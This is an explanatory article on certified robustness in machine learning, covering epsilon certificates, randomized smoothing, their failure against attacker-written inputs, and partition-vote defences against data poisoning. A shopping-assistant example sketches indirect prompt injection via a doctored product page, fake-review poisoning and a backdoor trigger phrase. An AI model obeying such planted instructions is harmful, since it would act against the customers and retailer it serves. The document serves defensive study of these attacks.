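# Robustness guarantees for machine learning when an attacker controls the data source

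## What a robustness certificate promises

A robustness guarantee in machine learning, also called a certificate, is a proof that a model's output will stay the same, or stay correct, under every attack of a stated kind. The most developed guarantees cover small changes to an input. For example, a certificate can show that a model's answer for a photograph will not change if an attacker alters the pixels by less than a fixed amount, usually written ε (epsilon).

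Many systems now take in data that their operators didn't write. Language models learn from scraped web pages, shops train models on customer reviews, and assistants read documents returned by a search. An attacker who writes one of those pages may not have altered anything, and there may be no honest original to compare it with. Other guarantees cover this situation by counting examples or data sources, or by restricting what the data can affect, instead of measuring a distance. Much of their vocabulary comes from the ε certificate, so this section starts there.

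### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier is a function F that takes an input x, such as an image or an email, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has adjusted, often too slightly for people to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong class. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the example of an audio clip that listeners hear as "What is the time?" but a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting".

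Any proof about such attacks requires a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants. The attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), grades attackers' knowledge from "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than submit queries, to "white-box", where the attacker knows the training data and the model's full design.

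Without a proof, the evidence for a defence is limited to the attacks that people have tried on it. Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and, in separate work, circumvented thirteen published defences. Even the failure of a strong attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of a handwritten eight with projected gradient descent, a standard method that follows the model's gradients towards an error. After 200 steps with ten random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change of the permitted size that caused the network to classify the image as a two.

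A certificate guarantees that no permitted change can alter the answer, including changes that no known attack would find. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the attacker knows or wants, even if they have read the source code. The only part of the threat model it depends on is the attack budget, the assumed limit on what the attacker can change. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.

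### Local robustness and sound certifiers

The formal property behind most certificates is local robustness. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at an input x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A robustness certificate guarantees that every input within distance ε of x gets the same answer as x. The certified radius is the distance for which someone has proved this.

Most work in the field uses one of two distance measures. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

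Researchers mostly choose the value of ε by convention. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, tests at 0.1 and 0.3 on handwritten digits and at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, to match earlier papers. Using the same values makes sense for comparing methods, but it doesn't show what any particular attacker can do.

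The symbol ε has different meanings in different papers. Cohen and colleagues use it for random noise. Work on poisoned data often uses it for the share of the data that the attacker controls. In learning theory it is often the target error rate, and in differential privacy it is often the privacy loss, a bound on how much one person's record can affect an algorithm's output. A statement such as "robust for ε = 0.1" can therefore mean several unrelated things. Below, ε stands for a distance, and η stands for the share of training examples that an attacker controls.

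A certifier takes an input and either confirms that the model is locally robust there or declines to. It is sound if it never wrongly confirms robustness. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a certifier that always declines is sound. Completeness is harder, because the certifier must confirm every robust input and find a real adversarial example for every other input. Mangal and colleagues point out that complete certification of neural networks is NP-complete, and complete methods have trouble scaling to modern networks. Practical certifiers are therefore incomplete, and when one declines, either an attack exists or the method was too imprecise to rule one out.

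### How randomized smoothing produces a radius

The most widely applicable certifier works by adding noise. Cohen and colleagues take any classifier f, which they call the base classifier, and build from it a "smoothed" classifier g:

1. Make many copies of the input x and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every coordinate of every copy.
2. Run f on the copies and count how often each class comes out.
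3. Return the most frequent class as g's answer.
4. Work out a lower bound p_A on the probability of that class under noise, and an upper bound p_B on the probability of any other class.

The certified radius, in ℓ2 distance, is then

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ = 0.5, and f returns the top class on 90% of noisy copies and another class on 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change shorter than that can alter g's answer at x. On the scale given earlier, the attacker could shift one pixel by about 163 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each, and achieve nothing.

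The guarantee holds because when the attacker shifts x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies also shifts by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. We know only that f gives the top class on 90% of the old cloud, so the proof works by finding the lowest share the top class could have on the new cloud for any f that fits this fact. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, shows that the worst case is an f that splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that f, the top class keeps a share of Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. With σ = 0.5, the share is about 75% for a shift of 0.3 and about 61% for a shift of 0.5, and it reaches 50%, a tie, at 0.64.

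This argument doesn't depend on how f works inside, so smoothing applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight if only the two probabilities are known, because for any shift beyond R, some f consistent with them changes its answer. The shape of the protected region depends on the noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only a ball in ℓ2 distance, and that researchers have used other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes.

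Certification requires many samples because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to bound its probability, accepting a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. If the network assigned 90,000 of those 100,000 copies to the top class, the lower bound on p_A would be about 0.897 and the radius about 0.63 instead of 0.64. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large benchmark with a thousand classes, took them 110 seconds. The method has barely changed since. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same kind of formula and the same 0.1% failure level, with 10,000 samples on CIFAR-10.

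Certification also reduces accuracy, because f has to recognise noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2.0. Seven years later, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5 and 24.8% at radius 2.0. The result at radius 2.0 is an improvement, but both figures are still far below the method's 72.3% accuracy on clean images.

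Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues turned into an effective training method, replaces each input coordinate with the interval of values within ε of it, then computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer through the network. It certifies the input if the lower bound on the correct class's score is higher than the upper bound on every other class's score. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network and requires no sampling, but the bounds are usually loose unless developers train the network to keep them tight.

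Another family of methods, called Lipschitz certification, limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the gap between the top score and the runner-up can shrink by at most K per unit of distance, a gap of Δ certifies a radius of Δ/K. Certification is quick because developers can compute K once, before deployment. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the method to ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters, so deterministic certificates for image classifiers are no longer limited to small networks.

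### From one input to a whole system

An operator cannot tell from the radius at a single input how well the model will do under attack. Mangal and colleagues formalised two guarantees that address this problem, one for testing a model before release and one for running it.

The testing guarantee uses verified robust accuracy, the fraction of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a sound certifier confirms that no change of size at most ε alters the prediction. If an attacker moves each input by at most ε without changing its true class, accuracy on the attacked data is at least the verified robust accuracy on the clean data. This is because the model's prediction on each certified input stays the same, so every input counted in the verified robust accuracy is still classified correctly after the attack. The remaining inputs can only add to the total.

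To justify the step about the true class, Mangal and colleagues assume that inputs of different true classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the true class stays constant within ε of every clean input. This is plausible for photographs of cats and trucks at the usual small radii, and they cite evidence that standard image datasets satisfy the separation condition. The measured score also has sampling error. If a model scores 60% on 10,000 randomly drawn test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, puts the true score above 58.7% with 95% confidence.

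Verified robust accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. The two can be close. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network that classified 54% of 200 clean test images correctly. At an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255, the best certifier verified 50% of the images, and the network classified 51% correctly under projected gradient descent. At 2/255 both figures were 39.5%, so that is the network's exact robust accuracy on those images.

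The run-time guarantee works without knowing the true class. The system runs a certifier on each input x as it arrives. If the certifier confirms that the model gives the same answer at every point within ε of x, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. If an attacker made x by moving some original input by at most ε, the original lies within ε of x, so a certified answer is the one the model would have given without the attack. The check has to be fast. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow and favour Lipschitz methods.

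A robustness certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how the field presents its results, describes a degenerate classifier that returns the same class for every input with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula would give every input a radius of about 0.34, even though the classifier would be useless.

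Both guarantees also assume that an untampered input lies within ε of the one the model receives. This is the clean example the attacker starts from in the testing guarantee, and the original input the attacker altered in the run-time guarantee. Neither proof covers an input that an attacker wrote from scratch.

### Where attackers can write

Whether that gap matters depends on where a system's data comes from. An untrusted data zone is any part of a system's training or run-time data that parties outside the operator's control can write. A trust boundary is the line where data passes from those parties into components the operator relies on.

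In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell reviewers to assume that attackers have compromised both the training data and the company supplying it. In their example, a firm scrapes oil-futures data from a well-known, trusted website. Someone later hacks the site, and the firm's model goes on learning from whatever the hacker puts there. Vetting providers would not have helped, because this one was honest throughout. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues also want reviewers to ask, among other questions, who can contribute to the training data and how the operator would know if someone had tampered with it.

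These questions rarely have complete answers for large models. Vassilev and colleagues observe that usually no single entity controls all the data used to train a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build applications. A published dataset is often a list of labels and links to other people's servers, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the linked domains and replace the content there.

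The timing of an attack determines what the attacker can change. At training time, an attacker inserts or modifies examples, which changes the model that everyone later uses. At run time the model is fixed, and the attacker changes its inputs. For predictive systems such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: training data control, model control, test data control, source code control, query access, and a "label limit", where the attacker can write training examples but somebody else labels them. Only test data control, which they describe as adding perturbations to the samples a deployed model receives, resembles the attack considered in an ε certificate.

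For generative systems, they list four attacker capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of the model, and resource control, which is the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model takes in at run time. Their definition doesn't limit the size of the modification. They add that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text on a retrieved page can work as a command. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Recent Microsoft guidance therefore recommends treating all external inputs as untrusted and requiring confirmation before an AI agent takes a high-risk action. Microsoft's security blog also describes prompt assembly, which combines user requests, memory and retrieved text, as a security boundary in its own right.

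A shopping assistant shows how the zones fit together. An online retailer trains the assistant partly on customer reviews. When a customer asks for a quiet kettle, the assistant searches the web, reads the pages it finds, recommends a product and can place the order.

| Data | Who can write it | When it acts | Capability in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews used for training | Anyone with an account, including sellers | Training time | Training data control |
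| Retrieved web pages | The site's owner, or whoever has hacked the site | Run time | Resource control |
| The request that starts a session | The customer | Run time | Query access |
| The retailer's price list and order records | The retailer's staff | Run time | None, while the retailer's own security holds |

There is one trust boundary where reviews enter the training set and another where retrieved text enters the prompt. The function that places orders is on the retailer's side of both, but it acts on model outputs based on text from the other side.

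A seller who wants the assistant to promote a particular kettle could post fake reviews, which would bias the model for every customer until the retailer retrains it. A doctored product page affects only the sessions in which the assistant retrieves it, but it can contain a direct instruction to buy. The seller can also combine the two in a backdoor attack, by planting an odd phrase in reviews that praise the kettle and then repeating it on the product page to trigger what the model has learned. The retailer can count the reviews, check which accounts posted them and see which site a page came from, but it can't measure how much the seller's page differs from an honest original, because the seller wrote the page from scratch.

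## Why a radius needs an untampered original

A robustness certificate protects against an attacker who takes an honest input and changes it slightly. The argument that it can't protect against an attacker who writes the whole input has four steps:

1. A certificate at an input x covers only the inputs within distance ε of x.
2. It therefore protects a system only if the attacker's input lies within ε of an untampered input that the model classifies correctly.
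3. An attacker who writes an input doesn't have to start from an untampered one.
4. So no ε describes this attacker, unless it is large enough to cover every possible input, and then only a classifier that always gives the same answer can have the certificate.

Step 1 is the definition of local robustness. The later steps depend on how the proofs use the original input, what real attackers do, and how large ε can get before it conflicts with accuracy.

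### What the original does in the proofs

The run-time guarantee described earlier assumes that an untampered original lies within ε of the input x that the system receives. The certifier can't check this because it has only x. Mangal and colleagues take this assumption from the threat model.

Suppose a spammer writes an email from scratch, the filter classifies it as legitimate, and a certifier confirms that every email within five edits of it would also pass. The certificate is true, but the operator learns from it only that slightly reworded copies of the spam would also get through.

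The original also provides the correct label for altered versions of it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the region around a labelled input as a way of spreading its label. If people have labelled a photograph "cat", researchers can treat every image within ε of it as a cat, which lets them test altered images automatically. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped introduce this method, and the paper explains that the method's inventors meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. An input written from scratch has no labelled neighbour, so someone has to label it.

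A certificate can cover any input within ε of a correctly classified input of the same true class, whether or not the attacker ever saw the latter. It could therefore by luck cover an input written from scratch, but an operator has no reason to expect this at the usual radii. Gilmer and colleagues note that sliding an image by one pixel, which people barely notice, is a large change in any ℓp distance (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞) for most images. If a shifted copy of the same photograph falls outside the radius, a new photograph of the same object will almost always fall outside it too.

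Current research still assumes an untampered original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) requires the attacker's input to stay so close to the original that people can't perceive the change. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe accuracy at a fixed radius as the measure researchers use throughout the field.

### Attackers who choose their own starting point

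How often real attackers start from an honest input is a question about security practice. Gilmer and colleagues approached it by sorting attackers according to what they can submit and who picks the starting point. They described five "action spaces", from the most restricted attacker to the least:

| Action space | Where the input comes from | Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
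| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random honest input, which the attacker alters | People can't tell the result from the original | No convincing case as of 2018 |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random honest input, which the attacker alters | The content has to survive | A pirate stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, cropped to evade automatic matching |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | It has to seem real to a person | An innocent-sounding advert that triggers a voice assistant |
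| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | It has to carry a certain message or function | Email spam, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The ε threat model comes closest to indistinguishable perturbation, where the attacker has to make an undetectable change. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random input and can change it by at most ε, but they knew of no applied work that had used these rules to secure a real system. They also looked for a product or service where an attacker would be limited to undetectable changes, and found none. Attackers often benefit from being harder to notice, but an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input.

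The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues concerns self-driving cars. Many papers motivate their defences with an attacker who alters a stop sign so subtly that people notice nothing but the car's classifier misreads it. They point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Designers already have to make the car safe when a sign is missing, because signs blow over in the wind.

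Spam and malware are stronger evidence for step 3, because both are long-standing, commercially important problems. Spammers who advertise in pictures compose the whole picture to get past a filter. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working. The seller in the shopping-assistant example has similar freedom, since the product page has to promote the kettle or carry the instruction to buy, but the seller can choose everything else on it. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches that don't reflect a complete understanding of each threat, but one realistic attacker who starts from nothing is enough to make the ε assumption unsafe for that system.

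Having an original doesn't always help either. In the boxing example, the operator holds the true broadcast and could measure how far the pirate stream differs from it. The difference will be large, because viewers will accept cropping, a wide border or a film of somebody's television. Gilmer and colleagues tested this kind of attack on the strongest classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which its developers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had broken it within that limit. When they changed only the background of each image, the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0%. The changes were so large that a region of that radius around a clean digit would have included images of other digits. In a simpler attack, which required no access to the model's internals, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. They needed a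 median of six attempts to cause an error.

Step 2 also requires the model to classify the original correctly, and attackers can exploit that requirement without altering any inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Against a classifier with 72.3% accuracy on clean images, like one described earlier, this would take fewer than four tries on average. A certificate at the misclassified image does not correct the error.

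### How large ε can be

An operator could try to cover more attackers by choosing a larger ε, but accuracy sets a limit. Suppose two inputs a and b have different true classes and are a distance D apart, and a classifier labels both correctly with a certificate of radius ε at each. If ε is D/2 or more, the midpoint between a and b lies within ε of both. The two certificates then require the classifier to give the midpoint two different classes, which is impossible. So a single ε for a whole dataset has to be less than half the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs.

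In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) studied four image datasets with pixel values from 0 to 1. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class, excluding a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

| Dataset | ε in typical tests | Smallest distance between classes | Limit on a uniform ε (half the distance) |
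|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The values that researchers usually test are all below the limit, and Yang and colleagues proved that robustness and accuracy don't have to conflict below it. Their proof constructs a classifier that returns the class nearest to the input. Suppose different classes lie at least 2r apart. An input from class A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by δ, each distance changes by at most δ, so the input is at most δ from A and at least 2r − δ from the others. As long as δ is less than r, A is still the nearest class.

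This is good evidence that small-radius certificates don't have to reduce accuracy in principle, although Yang and colleagues found that the training methods of the time fell well short of this. For inputs farther than r from the data, the classifier still returns the nearest class, but the proof doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct.

The radius would have to reach every image to cover an attacker who can submit any image. An all-black and an all-white colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels are 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance and about 388 apart in ℓ2 distance, the square root of the number of values in the image (150,528). The certified radii for ImageNet in the previous section were between 0.5 and 2. A certificate at the black image that reached the white one would cover every other image, so the classifier would have to give all of them the same answer.

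An attacker can easily find an input outside every certified region. Even if all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 had certificates at the limit of 0.106, the certified regions together would fill less than one part in 10^2000 of the space of possible images. Most of that space looks like random noise, so this fraction doesn't measure how likely an attack is to fool anyone.

Half the distance between classes can also be too high a limit. Yang and colleagues measured distances between existing images, but an attacker can make images that no dataset contains. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies invariance adversarial examples, which are inputs whose true class has changed while the classifier's output has stayed the same. If the region around a handwritten 3 contains an image that people would read as an 8, a classifier with a certificate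 for that region has to label that image a 3, so the certificate guarantees an error.

Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found these inputs inside the ℓp regions that robust classifiers aim to protect. Classifiers trained for ℓp robustness were more vulnerable to them than undefended ones. The testing guarantee assumes that the true class stays constant within ε of every clean input, and these findings undermine that assumption. It can fail even when the images in a dataset are well separated, so an operator has to check it for each ε by having people judge the images.

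### When a certifier confirms an attacked input

Cullen and colleagues argue that we can't detect attacked inputs by checking whether they get a certificate. They state as a theorem that a certificate at x may accompany a correct or incorrect prediction, so its existence gives no information about whether someone has attacked x.

This is because a radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. If x is clean and the model classifies it correctly, an attacker has to move x at least that far to cause an error. If x is an attack that has already succeeded, the nearest different answer may be the correct one. The degenerate classifier from the previous section is the extreme case, because it gives every input the same class and the same radius, whether or not the input has been tampered with.

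Cullen and colleagues mention, as a heuristic with no theoretical backing, that attacked inputs might tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to the boundary between two classes. Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large but natural-looking changes to images so that a smoothed classifier misclassified them and still issued a certificate. With a noise level of σ = 0.5, the average radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for clean ones, while on ImageNet it was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for clean ones. An operator who trusted only large radii would therefore have favoured the attacked images on CIFAR-10.

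Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with a form of interval bound propagation. With ε = 8/255, the larger networks correctly classified and certified about 29% of clean CIFAR-10 images on average. They misclassified and certified about 33% of the attacked ones. Every certificate was technically true, because it covered only images within ε of the attacked image, and the original was farther away than that.

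Certificates can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certified radii to skip regions where no adversarial example can exist. The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend that only people with trusted access to a model see its certificates.

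A certificate protects much less when the attacker's changes are small in a different distance from the one it uses. If an attacker changes each of d values by the same amount t, the ℓ2 length of the change is t√d, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers the change only up to t = 1/√d. For a photograph with 150,528 values, this is about 0.0026, or two-thirds of one brightness step out of 255. Brightening the whole photograph by one step has an ℓ2 length of about 1.52, so the certificate doesn't cover it, even though nobody would notice the difference.

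An ℓ∞ certificate also converts poorly to ℓ2 distance. A certificate of 8/255 covers changes of up to 8 steps to every value, but not a change of 9 steps to a single value, so it guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.031. An operator therefore has to know which distance suits the attacker's changes and how large those changes can be.

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that incomplete protection is still an improvement, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences, and warn of "security theater". Their technical criticism doesn't depend on this prediction, which they support mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees.

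### The case for keeping ℓp certificates

Mangal and colleagues know about most of these objections and still defend research on ℓp certificates. They concede that others have criticised the threat model as too weak, because real attackers don't limit themselves to small changes, and as too strong, because setting every pixel exactly requires complete control over the input. Both criticisms raise the same problem for untrusted data, which is that an attacker with that much control can usually replace the input altogether.

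Their main argument is that ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. An attacker who can write any input can also write a near-copy of an honest one, so a model that fails on near-copies also fails against this attacker. The argument is sound. It is also compatible with the four-step argument, because it treats small-change robustness as necessary but not sufficient. An operator could reasonably reject a model that fails the test without relying on one that passes.

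The minimal requirement is harder to defend if meeting it makes a model worse in other ways. Jacobsen's result on label-changing inputs is one reason to worry that it does. Meeting the requirement may also reduce accuracy, and a defence that causes more errors on ordinary inputs makes the test set attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues give a way to weigh this loss. In a comparison they reproduce, one defended model was a better choice than an undefended model only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second defended model was not the best choice at any share of attackers.

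Goodfellow disagreed with his coauthors about how much ordinary test error matters, and the paper records his view separately. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and a model can have very few errors that are all easy to exploit. In his view, the right balance depends on the conditions in which the model will run. That seems the better position for an operator with untrusted data, who has to estimate how many inputs come from attackers anyway. It doesn't justify a fixed ε, since developers would still have to test the attacks the system will really face.

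Mangal and colleagues add that ℓp robustness can carry over to other kinds of change, and cite experiments in which it did. Gilmer and colleagues had reported that the best ℓp defences didn't seem to carry over to other changes, and their background attack is an example. Experiments can show carry-over only for particular models and attacks, so they can't extend a certificate beyond the region that its proof covers.

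Methods built for ℓp distances can certify other changes if a few numbers can describe those changes. A rotated photograph may be far from the original when compared pixel by pixel, but a single angle describes the rotation. A certifier can prove that the model's answer stays the same for every angle between, say, −10° and 10°. Brau and colleagues describe a similar extension to text that counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage into another.

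These methods address the complaint that pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice. They could help with a pirate stream, where the operator holds the original broadcast and can list the likely transformations. But they still measure change from an original, such as the rotation of an upright photograph or the number of edits to an earlier text. When a seller writes a product page from scratch, there is no original, so there is no angle or edit count to limit.

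A certificate for attacker-written inputs would have to depend on what the inputs mean. It might guarantee, for example, that the model gives the same answer to every image that people would recognise as a cat. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can specify similarity in meaning formally enough to certify it, and they count this in favour of ℓp distances, which have exact definitions. Gilmer and colleagues likewise write that no obvious function can determine whether a change preserves the content of an image.

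Developers could train a second model to predict whether two inputs mean the same thing, and use its outputs to define the protected region. Gilmer and colleagues note that some of the best measures of image similarity are already deep neural networks, the type of system whose robustness is in question. Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore look for an input that fools the classifier and the second model at once, so any certificate that relies on the second model is unsound. Certifying the second model as well doesn't solve the problem, because that certificate would also need a radius and an untampered original.

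Researchers certify ℓp distances because meaning is hard to specify, but that doesn't show that attackers stay within those distances. Until someone finds a formal definition of similarity that matches human judgement, a certificate for attacker-written data has to limit something the operator can count or control.

### A contest with no distance limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing models in a public contest with no distance limit. Defenders would submit a classifier that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get the full code and the trained model, and could submit any image they liked. If a panel of human judges agreed unanimously that an image clearly showed a bird, and the model confidently called it a bicycle, the attacker would win, and that one mistake would be enough to break the defence.

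The task was deliberately easy. People can reliably tell birds from bicycles, and ordinary image classifiers could already reach perfect accuracy on normal test photographs. The rules excluded any image the judges found ambiguous, so attackers couldn't win with a picture halfway between the two classes. A model could abstain on every image from an attacker, but it had to classify at least 80% of a private set of normal photographs correctly, so it couldn't abstain on everything.

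The proposal began with a warm-up round against three fixed attacks, two that searched for changes to individual pixels and one that moved or rotated the image. In the main contest, half of the total prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days after the organisers offered a prize for breaking it, and successful attackers would share the rest.

This design works without an original because people label each attacking image, but it can test only images that somebody has submitted and judges have looked at. Ninety days without a successful attack would be good evidence for a defence, but a new attack could still break it later. A proof would have to cover every clear picture of a bird, including those that nobody has made yet, so it would require the formal definition of meaning that Mangal and colleagues consider out of reach. According to Brau and colleagues, certifying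 that a prediction is correct would require the model to have the true answer at run time, and no current approach comes close.

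## Counting the training examples an attacker controls

A certificate for attacker-written data can assume a limit on how many training examples the attacker controls without restricting what those examples contain. For example, a seller who posts five fake reviews could write any text and give any rating in them.

Counting also provides an original to compare against, which a distance certificate lacks. The original is the same training set without the seller's reviews. The retailer may not know which reviews to remove, but if there are only a few, a proof can cover every possible choice of them and guarantee that the model would have given the same answer without them.

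The size of an attack is the number of examples that must be inserted or deleted to turn the original training set into the attacked one. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it means deleting the old version and inserting a new one. The certified count for an answer is the largest number of changes for which a proof shows that the answer stays the same.

### Voting across separate parts of the data

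Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained certified counts by training many models on separate data:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example's own content, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
3. Run all k models on a new input and return the most common answer, breaking ties in favour of whichever class comes first in a fixed list.

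This is a partition vote. Suppose class A wins with n_A votes and a rival class B gets n_B. The certified count against B is

⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 if A would, and the brackets mean rounding down. The certified count for the answer is the smallest of these values over all rivals.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, so it can affect only one model. After r changes, at most r models can vote differently. In the worst case, all r switch from A to B, so A loses r votes, B gains r, and the gap shrinks by 2r. As long as r is no larger than the certified count, the gap is still at least t, and A still wins.

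Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16 for label A over label B. At worst, nine insertions switch nine votes and produce a 25–25 tie, so the answer survives nine insertions if A wins ties and only eight if B does.

The hash has to depend on the example alone. If the operator assigned examples to parts in rotation, one insertion at the top of the list would move every later example into a different part. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. The hash doesn't have to be secret, because the proof already covers an attacker who aims each poisoned example at a different model that had voted for the winner.

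The operator also doesn't need a clean copy of the data to calculate the count, because the theorem holds for any training set, including one that already contains poisoned examples. If the attacker inserted no more examples than the certified count, the proof covers the set without those examples, so a model trained on that set would give the same answer.

The guarantee also covers backdoor attacks. When an input contains a trigger phrase, the certificate shows that models trained without the attacker's examples would have given the same answer to that input, phrase included. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that this protects the system only if the trigger wouldn't have fooled clean models.

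A certified count can't exceed half the number of models, so the maximum with 50 models is 25, reached when the vote is unanimous. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit but gives each model less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The median certified count in the table is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

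| Dataset | Training examples | Parts | Accuracy with no attack | Median certified count | Count as a share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 0.010% |

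The method works well on MNIST because a model can learn something about digits from very few images. With 3,000 parts, each model trains on about 20 images and is right 49.5% of the time, but the vote is right 93.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, each model trains on about 50 images and is right 23.2% of the time. The vote is right on 44.5% of test images, so the method can't guarantee correct predictions for half of them, however few training examples the attacker controls.

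Counts are much higher when the attacker can change labels but not the examples themselves. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be split into parts. Levine and Feizi reached a median count of 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10, or 0.78% of the training set, with 89.0% accuracy.

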